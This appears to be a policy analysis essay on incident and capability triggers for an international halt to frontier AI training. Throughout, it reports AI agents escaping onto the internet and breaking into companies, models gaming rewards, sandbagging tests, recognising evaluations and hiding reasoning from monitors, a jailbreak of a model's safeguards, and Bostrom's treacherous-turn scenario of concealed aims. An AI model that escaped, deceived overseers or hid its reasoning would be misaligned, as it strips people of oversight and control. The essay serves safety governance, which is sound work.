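In May, agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission, and the company kept training. In September, a model again got onto the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The September escape does not sound worse than the one in May, so the breach in between probably made the company quicker to stop. But by September OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, learned how well Astra could hack, and come under much closer public scrutiny after July. In addition, the leaders who later dealt with the July outage had not learned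 in May how significant the team's observations were.

Anthropic made some of its largest changes before the July disclosures. In February, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier copy because the model had started to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It also began a security drive that temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of the teams had met their security targets by early summer, although Axios reported these moves alongside the summer's pauses, which makes them look like a response to the incidents.

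A developer can therefore slow down because of its own observations, without a public incident or a dangerous test score. Anthropic's delay to pretraining in November is another example. Companies' choices also depend on how much delay they think they can accept. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She argues that developers should take as long as they need to reach a reasonable standard of safety, rather than wait for a fixed period. The article cautions that nothing guarantees they will take enough time, partly because of market pressure.

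### The government order of June

The US government responded fastest to an event in which no model had broken into anything. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for public use. Researchers at Amazon found a way around these safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a scramble inside the White House after Amazon's report. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone.

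The finding may have been a false alarm. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's work, several weaker models identified the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reports that government testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after it improved them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the controls had been relaxed. Full access returned on 1 July.

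The order shows that a government can act on a capability finding within days if it already has a suitable legal power. It also shows what can happen without an agreed threshold. Anthropic complained that governments had no common standard for deciding when a way around a model's safeguards is serious enough to justify action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has started to develop one that scores four things:

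- how far the method takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

Amazon's method would presumably have scored low on the first of these if weaker models could do the same work. A halt treaty could use a similar scale to decide whether a failed safeguard matters, but the companies drafting the scale are the ones it would restrain.

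### From the June call to the November summit

Before the Hugging Face breach, developers were already asking for a way to slow down. On 4 June, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI was doing a growing share of the company's development work and might one day design its own successors. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. According to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026), developers should be able to use that option if advanced systems begin to improve themselves faster than society can manage the risks.

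This condition resembles a trigger, but nobody could say when it had been met without a measure of how fast AI was improving itself, a limit to what society can manage, and someone to compare the two. Some critics also doubted the claim that AI might soon start improving itself, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The number of signatories later passed 1,200. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international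 coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not call for a stop or a pause, so the letter contains no trigger for one. OpenAI's endorsement, reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, goes slightly further. OpenAI expects that development may at some point accelerate so much that the world needs to slow it down, but does not specify how fast would be too fast.

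The June call and the July letter were mainly about AI speeding up its own development, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training that summer because of break-ins and hacking ability. The tools the signatories asked for, such as ways to verify a slowdown, would be useful in either case. But a treaty written in June and based on Anthropic's condition would not have required anyone to stop in July. Altman has connected the two concerns, saying that developers may have to slow down so that society has time to protect itself against new capabilities.

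In Congress, the security incidents led to calls for new laws. Rep. Lieu's office republished coverage of the Astra announcement that discusses a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. In late November, about two months after the voluntary White House accord, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She said it could not wait until 2027.

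In September, the US and China agreed to an incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Donald Trump and Xi Jinping now called "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is hard to tell how much the summer's incidents contributed to the agreement. An incident channel is an obvious response to them, but the two governments had other reasons to talk.

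Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still listed the channel among the aims of the talks. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also hoped the two countries would share their best methods for testing advanced models. Sharing these methods would help them prepare for a capability trigger.

After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and it would not restrict training. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that superintelligence was "almost completely good" but needed careful watching. He opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that might "control or stifle" the technology.

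## Would a halt that waits for an incident come too late?

A halt that waits for an incident could still stop AI-enabled hacking from getting much worse, but it would probably come too late to prevent an engineered pandemic. For AI systems that people cannot control, the answer depends mainly on whether small failures come before a large one.

### The timing condition

The window for action is the time from the first triggering event to the point after which a halt no longer prevents the harm. Within that time, people have to detect the event, establish that an AI system caused it, decide to halt, and stop the training. A trigger therefore works only if

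time to detect + time to attribute + time to decide + time to stop < window for action

Past events give a rough idea of the response lag. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents nine days after the attack began. Anthropic took at least 84 days to discover the earliest of its models' break-ins. In a case involving Medicare, the American health insurance programme, the government was notified 84 days after the access. After Chernobyl, governments took 153 days to adopt two conventions, neither of which required a halt to any activity.

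The table uses the nine days from the Hugging Face attack and the 153 days from Chernobyl. The other figures are invented.

| Step | Governments have agreed nothing beforehand | Governments have agreed on a trigger and inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and attribute | 9 days | 9 days |
| Decide | 153 days | 3 days |
| Stop and verify | 30 days | 2 days |
| Response lag | 192 days | 14 days |

An agreement made in advance removes most of the lag in this example, but it doesn't speed up detection. If detection took 84 days, the total lag would be 267 days without an advance agreement and 89 days with one. Once governments have a treaty, better monitoring may therefore save more time than a faster vote.

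Models also improve during the lag. In January 2026 METR estimated that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Other estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Over five months, about as long as the Chernobyl conventions took, task length would grow about 2.4 times with a four-month doubling time and about 3.3 times with METR's figure. Over 14 days it would grow by around a tenth. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, and METR now struggles to measure it for the newest models, but after five months negotiators would be regulating a newer generation of AI than the one that had alarmed them.

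### When the window closes

A training halt can prevent a model from being created only if it starts before the model's training ends, which can be months before the model does any harm.

Suppose that the developer of Heron, the invented model, trains it from day 1 to day 35 and trains a more dangerous successor from day 100 to day 170. The dates of the later signals are also invented.

| Signal | Day | Time left before the successor is finished |
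|---|---|---|
| A test shows that Heron can break into networks | 52 | 118 days |
| Heron escapes during internal use | 140 | 30 days |
| A gang uses Heron to lock hospital computers | 200 | None |

With a lag of 14 days, a halt triggered by the escape would take effect on day 154, before the successor was finished. A lag of 89 days would delay the halt until day 229, far too late to stop the training. Even with the 14-day lag, the developer would have a saved copy of the successor that was about three-quarters trained. If that copy was already dangerous, the last chance to prevent a dangerous model by halting training would have passed before the escape or soon after it, and the parties would need the power to lock the copy away or delete it.

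The hospital attack comes too late for a halt to stop either Heron or its successor. A late halt would still prevent the generation after that, which may be worth a great deal if each generation is more dangerous than the last. But this defense of incident triggers holds only if the successor does not itself cause an irreversible disaster, and if governments can manage the two finished models that a training halt leaves in use.

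### The lag of a capability trigger

Capability triggers have to meet the same condition. If evaluators test weekly copies of Heron and each test takes five days, they could take up to 12 days to detect a new ability. Deciding to halt would take another three days and stopping would take two, so the lag could reach 17 days, slightly longer than the 14 days for an incident.

A capability trigger can start the halt process earlier than an incident trigger, which could stop Heron's run only if Heron caused an incident during training. If Heron acquires the dangerous ability just after evaluators take a copy on day 14, they learn of it on day 26, and training stops on day 31, four days before the run ends. But if Heron acquires the ability a week later, the halt takes effect on day 38, three days after the run has finished. More frequent testing would solve this problem, provided that a half-trained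 copy reveals the ability.

A developer that tests only after training gives up much of this advantage. The parties could also lose it by demanding too much confirmation. If training continued during an eight-week limit eval, the lag would grow by 56 days. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra's hacking ability.

A capability trigger gives earlier warning than an incident trigger, but only if the tests detect the capability. If they miss it, an incident may be the first sign of it.

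### Why the first large harm might be the last

The argument that waiting would be too late rests on several premises, which apply to different dangers. One is that the first large harm may be irreversible. *If Anyone Builds It* applies this to superintelligence, arguing that once people face a hostile superintelligence, they have in effect already lost. It argues that any disaster people could learn from would almost certainly be caused by a much weaker AI. The damage done by weak systems may give little idea of what strong ones could do, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

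The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano partly agrees. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he thinks there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance. But he considers it very unlikely that a single failure would rapidly lead to doom in a world that had not already seen powerful AI. He expects that before any system could overpower humanity with some exotic technology, other systems would have either caused harm by more ordinary means or greatly advanced human research.

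Christiano and *If Anyone Builds It* disagree about how much warning people would get, but agree that people might not recover from losing control of a sufficiently powerful system. On either view, a halt triggered only after such a loss would be useless, so a treaty has to make a much smaller incident the trigger.

A second premise is that a badly damaged society may be unable to organise a halt. Inspectors need to travel, officials need to communicate, and leaders need time for matters other than the emergency. The COVID-19 pandemic provides mixed evidence. Governments closed borders and schools within weeks, which shows that they can take drastic action during a disaster, but they took more than three years to reach an agreement on preventing another pandemic. A training halt is more like that agreement than like the closures, unless governments have prepared it so thoroughly that a minister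 can order it by phone.

The premise that released weights stay released is the easiest to defend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated that the best open models trail the frontier by about four months. On that estimate, an ability that appears in a closed model today will be available for download in about four months, unless a halt reaches the developers of open models first. With a response lag of 192 days, the halt would come about 70 days too late, while a lag of 14 days would leave more than three months to spare. But a training halt does not stop developers from publishing models they have already trained, so the agreement would also have to restrict the release of weights.

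### The treacherous turn

The remaining premise is that a capable system with hostile aims might deliberately avoid the small failures that an incident trigger depends on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn" in a 2014 book. In his scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so more reliably as it becomes more intelligent. Once it is strong enough, it acts on its real aims without warning.

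*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, describes how sensible people could come to trust a dangerous AI. Early driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sealed environment and let it out because its behavior improves as they increase its intelligence. This is a disastrous mistake, because the link between intelligence and safety that held for weak systems does not hold for strong ones.

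An incident trigger would never fire in the later part of this story. Worse, the falling number of accidents would look like a reason to relax the trigger.

Bostrom describes several ways in which a treacherous turn could occur. Most obviously, an AI could hide its aims to survive until it is stronger. But it might also let its developers shut it down, if it expects them to build a successor with similar aims. It could even malfunction in a way that leads engineers to draw a reassuring but false lesson, so that investigating the incident would make matters worse by increasing their trust in the next system.

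An AI might also turn on people without having planned to. In Bostrom's example, a system has the final goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, so it helps. When it becomes intelligent enough, it realises that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, and even a perfect lie detector would have found no deception before the system had the idea.

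Christiano's main objection is that training works against systems that hide what they can do. Developers constantly train models to produce impressive results. A model that held back would score badly, and training would tend to adjust its internal numbers towards whatever scores better. Christiano therefore expects that before any system can do something extraordinary, people will have seen another system do something slightly less extraordinary.

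This is a good reply about hidden abilities but a weaker one about hidden aims. A model could show everything it can do and still conceal what it would do if nobody could stop it. A model with hostile aims might even try to score as highly as possible, because high scores lead its developer to give it more responsibility. Christiano accepts that many different motives could produce good behaviour in training, because good behaviour helps a model keep its influence. His objection therefore supports capability triggers more than incident triggers.

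He also thinks researchers can study deception in weaker models before it becomes dangerous. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional*, a newsletter summary of his and other researchers' views, gives a non-catastrophic treacherous turn as an example of evidence that might change his mind about the level of risk. A model might turn on its developers too early because it had overestimated its strength or underestimated their monitoring, and such an incident would be an almost ideal trigger for a halt.

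Results from 2025 and 2026 partly fit this hope. OpenAI caught o3 misbehaving in a test for deliberate underperformance, and researchers can study models that deceive people this clumsily. But newer models are better at recognising tests, so the next deceptive ones may be harder to catch.

In OpenAI's re-creation of the Hugging Face breach, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, though its predecessor did. Better training could explain this improvement, or Astra could have behaved well because it recognised the setting. The result does not show that Astra is deceptive, but Bostrom warns against relying on this kind of result by itself.

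Developers can try to draw out a treacherous turn under controlled conditions. They might plant a fake security flaw that seems to offer a way out and watch whether the model uses it. If it does, they can let it believe it has escaped and see what it does next. A model that then stole money or attacked a laboratory inside the simulation would provide far more convincing evidence than one that engineers stopped at the first step. A treaty could count such a result as a trigger even though no model had really escaped. But a sufficiently careful model would ignore the fake flaw, so an absence of such results would prove little.

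### How often near misses come first

Near misses outnumber disasters in many fields, and supporters of incident triggers hope the same will be true of AI. How much this would help depends on how many near misses people notice.

Suppose that each dangerous failure of an AI system has a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe and is otherwise a near miss. A near miss then comes first 90% of the time. If people notice only half of the near misses, the chance that they notice at least one before the catastrophe is

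(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1) = 82%

If they notice only one in ten, the chance falls to 47%. These figures are invented, but they show that near misses can be common and yet give no warning. The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. If one hidden flaw affects every copy of a model, the copies might all fail together.

A warning is less likely if an AI system is treacherous and acts only when it expects to succeed. Such a system has reason not to make small attempts first, because they could alert people. Perhaps 80% of its attempts would become catastrophes. Even if people noticed half of the failed attempts, the chance of a warning before a catastrophe would be only 11%.

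The events of 2026 suggest that near misses and minor incidents come first, at least for current models. They are weaker evidence that people notice these warnings, since OpenAI missed several and Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement. Mandatory reporting and routine searches of old records would therefore make an incident trigger much more useful. The record is also biased for the most extreme dangers, because no one would be left to study a history in which the catastrophe came first.

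### No fire alarm

Even if people notice a warning, they may not act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued this in a 2017 essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was answering people who wanted to postpone AI safety work until AGI was closer, but the argument also applies to governments waiting for an incident.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% reacted when two actors in the room ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone tries to appear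 calm while checking how the others are reacting, and therefore sees calm people.

A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. This works even though an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no such alarm. There may be many warning signs, but experts will always be able to dispute what they mean.

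He gives historical reasons to expect such disputes. In 1901, two years before he helped build the first powered aeroplane, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. If the people closest to an invention can be this wrong, others are unlikely to do better. AI researchers' forecasts have also varied greatly with the wording of the question. In a survey of 352 researchers, they gave machines an even chance of being able to do all human work within 121 years under one wording and within 44 years under another. A reader of the essay suggested that earlier questions in the survey might explain part of the gap.

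These examples matter for the timing condition because the parties can only forecast the window, meaning how long they have before a halt becomes useless. They can measure the lag, meaning how long they take to detect an incident and decide what to do, and they can practise to shorten it. A treaty that leaves only a small margin between the expected lag and the expected window would rely on a kind of forecast that experts have often got badly wrong.

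MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes Yudkowsky's view that people who wait will at best act when it is too late to help much, and in the average case will not act "until after it's essentially over".

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, disagrees with his account of how people respond to danger. Grace (2021) points out that literal fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a ringing alarm, a participant surrounded by unconcerned actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some had reportedly been reluctant to leave their meals or go without paying.

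Grace thinks people usually escape dangers without any single alarm. Evidence builds up, some people risk embarrassment by speaking first, and this makes it easier for others to follow. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. She admits that the process may not be good enough for AI, but she does not think people must either act before they are convinced or wait to die.

The events of 2026 look more like Grace's account than Yudkowsky's. There was no single moment when everyone agreed, but hundreds of scientists and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed public appeals, and the heads of leading companies talked openly about slowing down. Fear of embarrassment therefore no longer seems to be the main obstacle, at least inside the industry. But the growing concern had not led to an international halt by early December. Grace's process has no deadline,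 so it could work as she describes and still be too slow.

A trigger agreed in advance is an attempt to create the alarm that Yudkowsky says will not exist. He is probably right that no event will prove the danger to everyone, but a fire alarm does not prove that there is a fire either. It works because people have already agreed what to do when it rings, and a treaty could give an AI incident the same status. Grace's examples suggest that agreement alone may not be enough. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. Governments that had never rehearsed a halt might behave like the people who sat and waited for instructions.

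Advance commitments can also disappear before anyone needs them, as Anthropic's promise to pause training did a few months before the summer's incidents. A prepared response helps only if it is still in force when an incident happens and someone is willing to use it.

### Gradual or sudden progress

Much of the disagreement about warnings comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress just before it becomes powerful enough to transform the world. Researchers call this period "takeoff". In a fast takeoff, AI goes from fairly limited to overwhelmingly powerful with little in between. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems change the world before the most powerful ones arrive.

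*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* argues that if takeoff is fast, the risk that AI will seize control never looks much more obvious beforehand than it did when the post appeared. If takeoff is slow, many of the same problems show up earlier in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and companies have commercial reasons to work on them. An incident trigger therefore has a reasonable chance of halting training in time if takeoff is slow, but very little chance if it is fast.

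Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the more familiar 3%, at which output takes about 23 years to double. So even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history, and governments might have only a few years of obvious upheaval in which to respond. Christiano thinks AI will probably take years to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable, but he sees a real chance that it will take months.

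Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, who argued for gradual progress, still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Suppose an incident trigger never works in a fast takeoff and works three times out of four in a slow one. It would then have a 50% chance of working overall (two-thirds of three-quarters). The three-quarters figure is invented, and Christiano may have changed his estimate since. Still, someone who thinks progress will probably be gradual could reasonably refuse to rely on an incident trigger alone.

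The visible failures of 2025 and 2026 do not settle whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden. Imperfect systems escaped test environments and broke into companies without causing a catastrophe, as a believer in gradual progress would expect. Someone who expects a sudden jump can also accept all of this, because the jump would come later, from systems that are better at research or at improving themselves. The failures show that present systems provide warnings, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the last warning will come early enough.

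Slow progress can create a different problem, because several developers may have powerful systems at the same time. A halt would then have to reach all of them, and one of the systems may already be unsafe. The parties would have more time to notice the danger, but they would also have more systems to check.

### Cyber misuse

A halt triggered by an incident is most likely to come in time if the incident is a cyberattack. Most victims can eventually restore their computers, so a halt may still help after the first serious attack. It could keep criminals from getting a better model while companies fix the flaws that the current one can find.

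Governments may be able to tell quickly that AI contributed to an incident, but they cannot count on it. When attackers used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of the code changes was a clear sign of AI. After a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was not immediately clear whether AI had contributed. A trigger that required proof of AI's role could have fired after the Mexican breach but not, at least at first, after the Minnesota attack.

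The four-month lag of open models gives governments a practical deadline. If they halt training and restrict the release of weights within that time, attackers without their own laboratory may never get a downloadable model as capable as the one that caused the alarm. A later halt can only keep them from getting something better. That may still be valuable, since defenders would no longer face a new kind of attacker every few months.

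This fairly hopeful conclusion does not apply to every cyberattack. An attack that shut down power grids in several countries for weeks could kill many people and might also disrupt the communications governments would need to arrange a halt. A successful cyberattack on one important system should therefore be enough to trigger a halt.

### Engineered pandemics

A halt called after a pandemic begins would do little to limit the harm, because stopping the training of new models has no effect on a virus that is already spreading, and the model that helped design it remains available. Investigators may take years to discover whether AI was involved, if they ever do. Meanwhile, the pandemic could kill millions of people, as COVID-19 did, with an estimated 15 million to 35 million excess deaths.

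Barnett and Scher doubt that better defences would solve the problem, because biological weapons appear much easier to use than to defend against. They also expect the open release of highly capable models to make biological attacks more likely. If they are right, a halt needs to come before a model that can guide an amateur through making such a weapon is available without reliable safeguards, because after that an attack depends on whether somebody decides to use the model.

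If police foiled a plot in which a chatbot had given expert-level help, governments could still have time to halt training and withdraw the model. But governments that wait for an incident would be relying on the police to catch the first serious attacker.

A capability trigger is therefore much better suited to this danger, even though written biology tests can cause false alarms. A needless two-month halt while researchers run a better test would do far less harm than an outbreak.

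### Loss of control

In a loss of control, an AI system might become impossible to stop without anybody noticing. People could go on using it happily, and the first visible harm might come much later. The evidence that would persuade the most sceptical officials may also arrive after the system can no longer be stopped. One researcher said that an AI taking control of a data centre would change his mind about the danger, but by then it would probably be too late.

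A treaty should count a model's attempts to evade human control as triggers for a halt, whether or not they succeed. If a model copies its weights to another machine, disables its monitoring or hides messages from its overseers, that is a warning even if engineers stop it within minutes. The parties could check reports of such attempts against the developer's records, and they would not have to agree on how much harm the model might have done.

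Whether a halt that waits for an incident would come too late depends partly on the risk of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system hides dangerous aims until it is able to act on them successfully. If systems with such aims are overconfident or badly coordinated, some will probably reveal themselves while people can still respond. If they are patient, the first attempt people notice may be one they cannot stop. Nobody can currently rule out either possibility, and the behaviour of today's models gives only limited evidence about much more capable ones. This uncertainty is a reason to halt after even a small attempt, and to have a second trigger that does not depend on misbehaviour, such as a capability found in testing.

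### AI-run AI research

AI systems that do AI research could shorten all the other windows. In an emergency-planning scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, a company's AI research becomes about ten times faster. A 14-day delay in responding would then allow as much progress as 140 days at the old pace, and the five months that governments took after Chernobyl would allow more than four years' worth. Shortages of computing power might prevent so large a speed-up, but even doubling the pace would halve the useful length of any window measured in calendar time.

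There may also be no incident to set off the trigger. A company that automates its research will see that as a success. Nobody is hurt, no system has to escape, and the first outsiders to learn of it may be customers who receive a surprisingly good model.

Christiano expects AI systems to get gradually better at research, as they do at other work, with no clear threshold at which they become able to improve themselves. If so, the parties would have to choose a measurable rate of progress as the trigger, such as Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one year, and check it often. At twice the normal pace, AI would make six to twelve months' worth of progress in the three to six months between Anthropic's risk reports.

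Faster research could also help with safety. Christiano expects that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they will also be able to greatly speed up work on making AI behave as intended. If he is right, automation may not lead straight to disaster, but developers would still have to devote enough of the extra effort to safety, and people would have to be able to check the results. A halt soon after the speed-up began would let developers keep using existing models for safety work but not to train a more capable successor.

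## Can one agreement use both kinds of trigger?

One agreement can use both kinds of trigger, but the second may catch few dangers that the first would miss, and it gives the parties another rule to abuse. Some researchers think no trigger is safe enough and want governments to ban large training runs from the start.

### Three combinations

Negotiators could combine the triggers in three main ways. The agreement could require a halt to training after either a failed test or an incident, or only after both. Alternatively, an incident could trigger a short automatic halt, and the results of tests run during that time would determine whether it continues.

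In an invented example, tests catch 60% of dangerous models in time, and near misses expose 30% in time. Tests also flag 10% of harmless models, and 20% of harmless models cause an apparent near miss that has an innocent explanation. If the two signals are independent within each group, both miss 28% of dangerous models (0.4 × 0.7), so an agreement that halts on either signal catches the other 72%. It also halts for 28% of harmless models, since 72% trigger neither signal (0.9 × 0.8). An agreement that requires both signals halts for only 2% of harmless models (0.1 × 0.2), but it catches only 18% of dangerous ones (0.6 × 0.3).

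If the tests run during the short automatic stop are no better than the routine ones, training stays halted in exactly the same cases as when the agreement requires both signals. Incidents involving other models cause only a brief interruption.

This design would work much better if a failed routine test could start a long halt by itself and evaluators used the short stop after an incident to run harder tests. Suppose the harder tests catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. Routine tests still catch 60% of dangerous models. Near misses lead evaluators to another 12%, and the harder tests catch 90% of those, or nearly 11% of all dangerous models. The agreement would then catch about 71% of dangerous models, compared with 72% for one that halts on either signal, with fewer than half as many long halts caused by false alarms.

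| What starts a long halt | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models halted for long | Harmless models stopped briefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal | 72% | 28% | None |
| Both signals | 18% | 2% | None |
| An incident, if routine tests confirm it | 18% | 2% | 18% |
| A failed test, or an incident that harder tests confirm | 71% | 12% | 16% |

A short stop could still last two months if the harder test takes as long as the 2025 biology trial. The stop would also have to be simple enough to start at once. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a pause on improving frontier models as a stopgap until the government has measures that allow training to resume. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for customers.

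### When both signals miss the same danger

Incidents and test results are unlikely to be independent signals. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them may also behave well in ordinary use until it can do serious harm.

Suppose a quarter of dangerous models can evade both signals. For the overall rates to remain at 60% and 30%, tests must catch 80% of the other dangerous models, and near misses must expose 40% of them. Halting on either signal then catches 88% of those models, or 66% of all dangerous ones. The incident trigger adds 6 percentage points to the 60% that tests catch alone, half as much as before, while false alarms remain at 28%. If 40% of dangerous models could evade both signals, tests would catch all the others, and the incident trigger would add only false alarms.

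OpenAI's Astra shows signs of such a shared blind spot. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that Astra could tell it was in a test about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Evaluators use this written reasoning to interpret test results, and developers can use it to spot misbehaviour during internal use, so losing it could weaken both triggers.

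Both triggers can also miss the same danger because people conceal it. A developer that reports its own test results and incidents can hide both, and the operators of a secret data centre report neither. The parties would therefore gain more from an incident trigger if some reports came from victims, police or other companies. Hugging Face, for example, discovered the July break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

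Incidents can also reveal what tests miss, as when OpenAI's staff saw new kinds of failure while using a model internally. In the best case, near misses would expose only models that had passed their tests, and halting on either signal would catch 90%. Nobody has enough data to say where the real figure would fall between 60% and 90%.

### Proposals that join the two

The closest thing to a joint proposal from Chinese and Western scientists is the statement the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued in Venice in September 2024. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the meeting focused on how to enforce the red lines from the group's earlier meeting in Beijing. Participants included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

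IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for agreements under which national safety authorities "commit to implement model registration and disclosures, incident reporting, tripwires, and contingency plans". An international body would make sure states adopted a minimum set of these measures.

The statement is fairly specific about capabilities. It proposes "early-warning thresholds", capability levels at which a model may cross or come close to crossing a red line. Past a threshold, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case "prior to further training or deployment". A safety case is a quantitative analysis meant to convince scientists that the design is safe. A state that adopted this requirement would have a capability trigger, because training would have to stop until the experts approved.

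The Venice statement calls for national authorities to develop a global contingency plan for severe incidents, but it does not propose a halt as part of that plan. It also does not explain how an incident should affect a model that has passed its tests. A treaty based on the statement would have a reporting system but would still need an incident trigger.

An earlier statement from the same group recommended a more drastic response. It said that crossing a red line should "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy (IDAIS, 2023). This would remove a dangerous model from use but would not stop the developer from training another. The group also wanted governments to track AI incidents, but it did not make an incident a reason for termination.

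Dario Amodei's November proposals for American law also cover both incidents and tested capabilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, and report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. Assessing risks before training would give a regulator earlier warning than testing before release, but the power to ban a release would not by itself stop the next training run.

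### How parties could abuse the triggers

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examines the conditions under which states might relax a limit on training compute. Companies with money at stake will try to satisfy whatever condition the agreement sets, regardless of its purpose. Others may try to keep the limits even after AI development has become safe. The same motives would apply to the triggers that start a halt.

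A developer could choose a test that its model is likely to pass. In one exercise that Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that specified only "testing by outsiders" would let a developer choose the first kind of test. A rival that had fallen behind could press for stricter tests just as the leader's model approached the threshold.

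Incidents can be abused in more dramatic ways. Finke warns that someone who wants limits to continue could deliberately cause AI incidents. For example, a government whose companies had fallen behind could secretly run a rival's model without safeguards and use it to attack a hospital's computers. Staging a near miss would be even easier, because a failed attack could still set off the trigger. A developer that wanted to keep training could hide a real near miss or blame it on a badly configured server.

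If either trigger alone can halt training, someone who wants a halt needs to fake only one, whereas if the agreement requires both, someone who wants to continue needs to suppress only one. Keeping the stop after an incident short gives a saboteur less to gain, since a harmless model should pass harder tests and resume training. But the saboteur could stage another incident as soon as training resumed. The parties could limit automatic stops to perhaps two a year and vote on any others, though the response to a real third incident would then be slower.

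Parties could also use accusations as an excuse to leave. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty while alleging that the United States had broken it. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's safety framework similarly lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A treaty with such a clause would give every party a reason to find violations by the others.

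### When to resume training

Existing models would probably remain in use during a halt, so they could still cause incidents. Finke thinks such incidents would be a reason to keep the limits, but their absence would be only weak evidence for relaxing them. A period without incidents mainly shows that people can manage the models they already have, and much less about the more capable models developers would train next.

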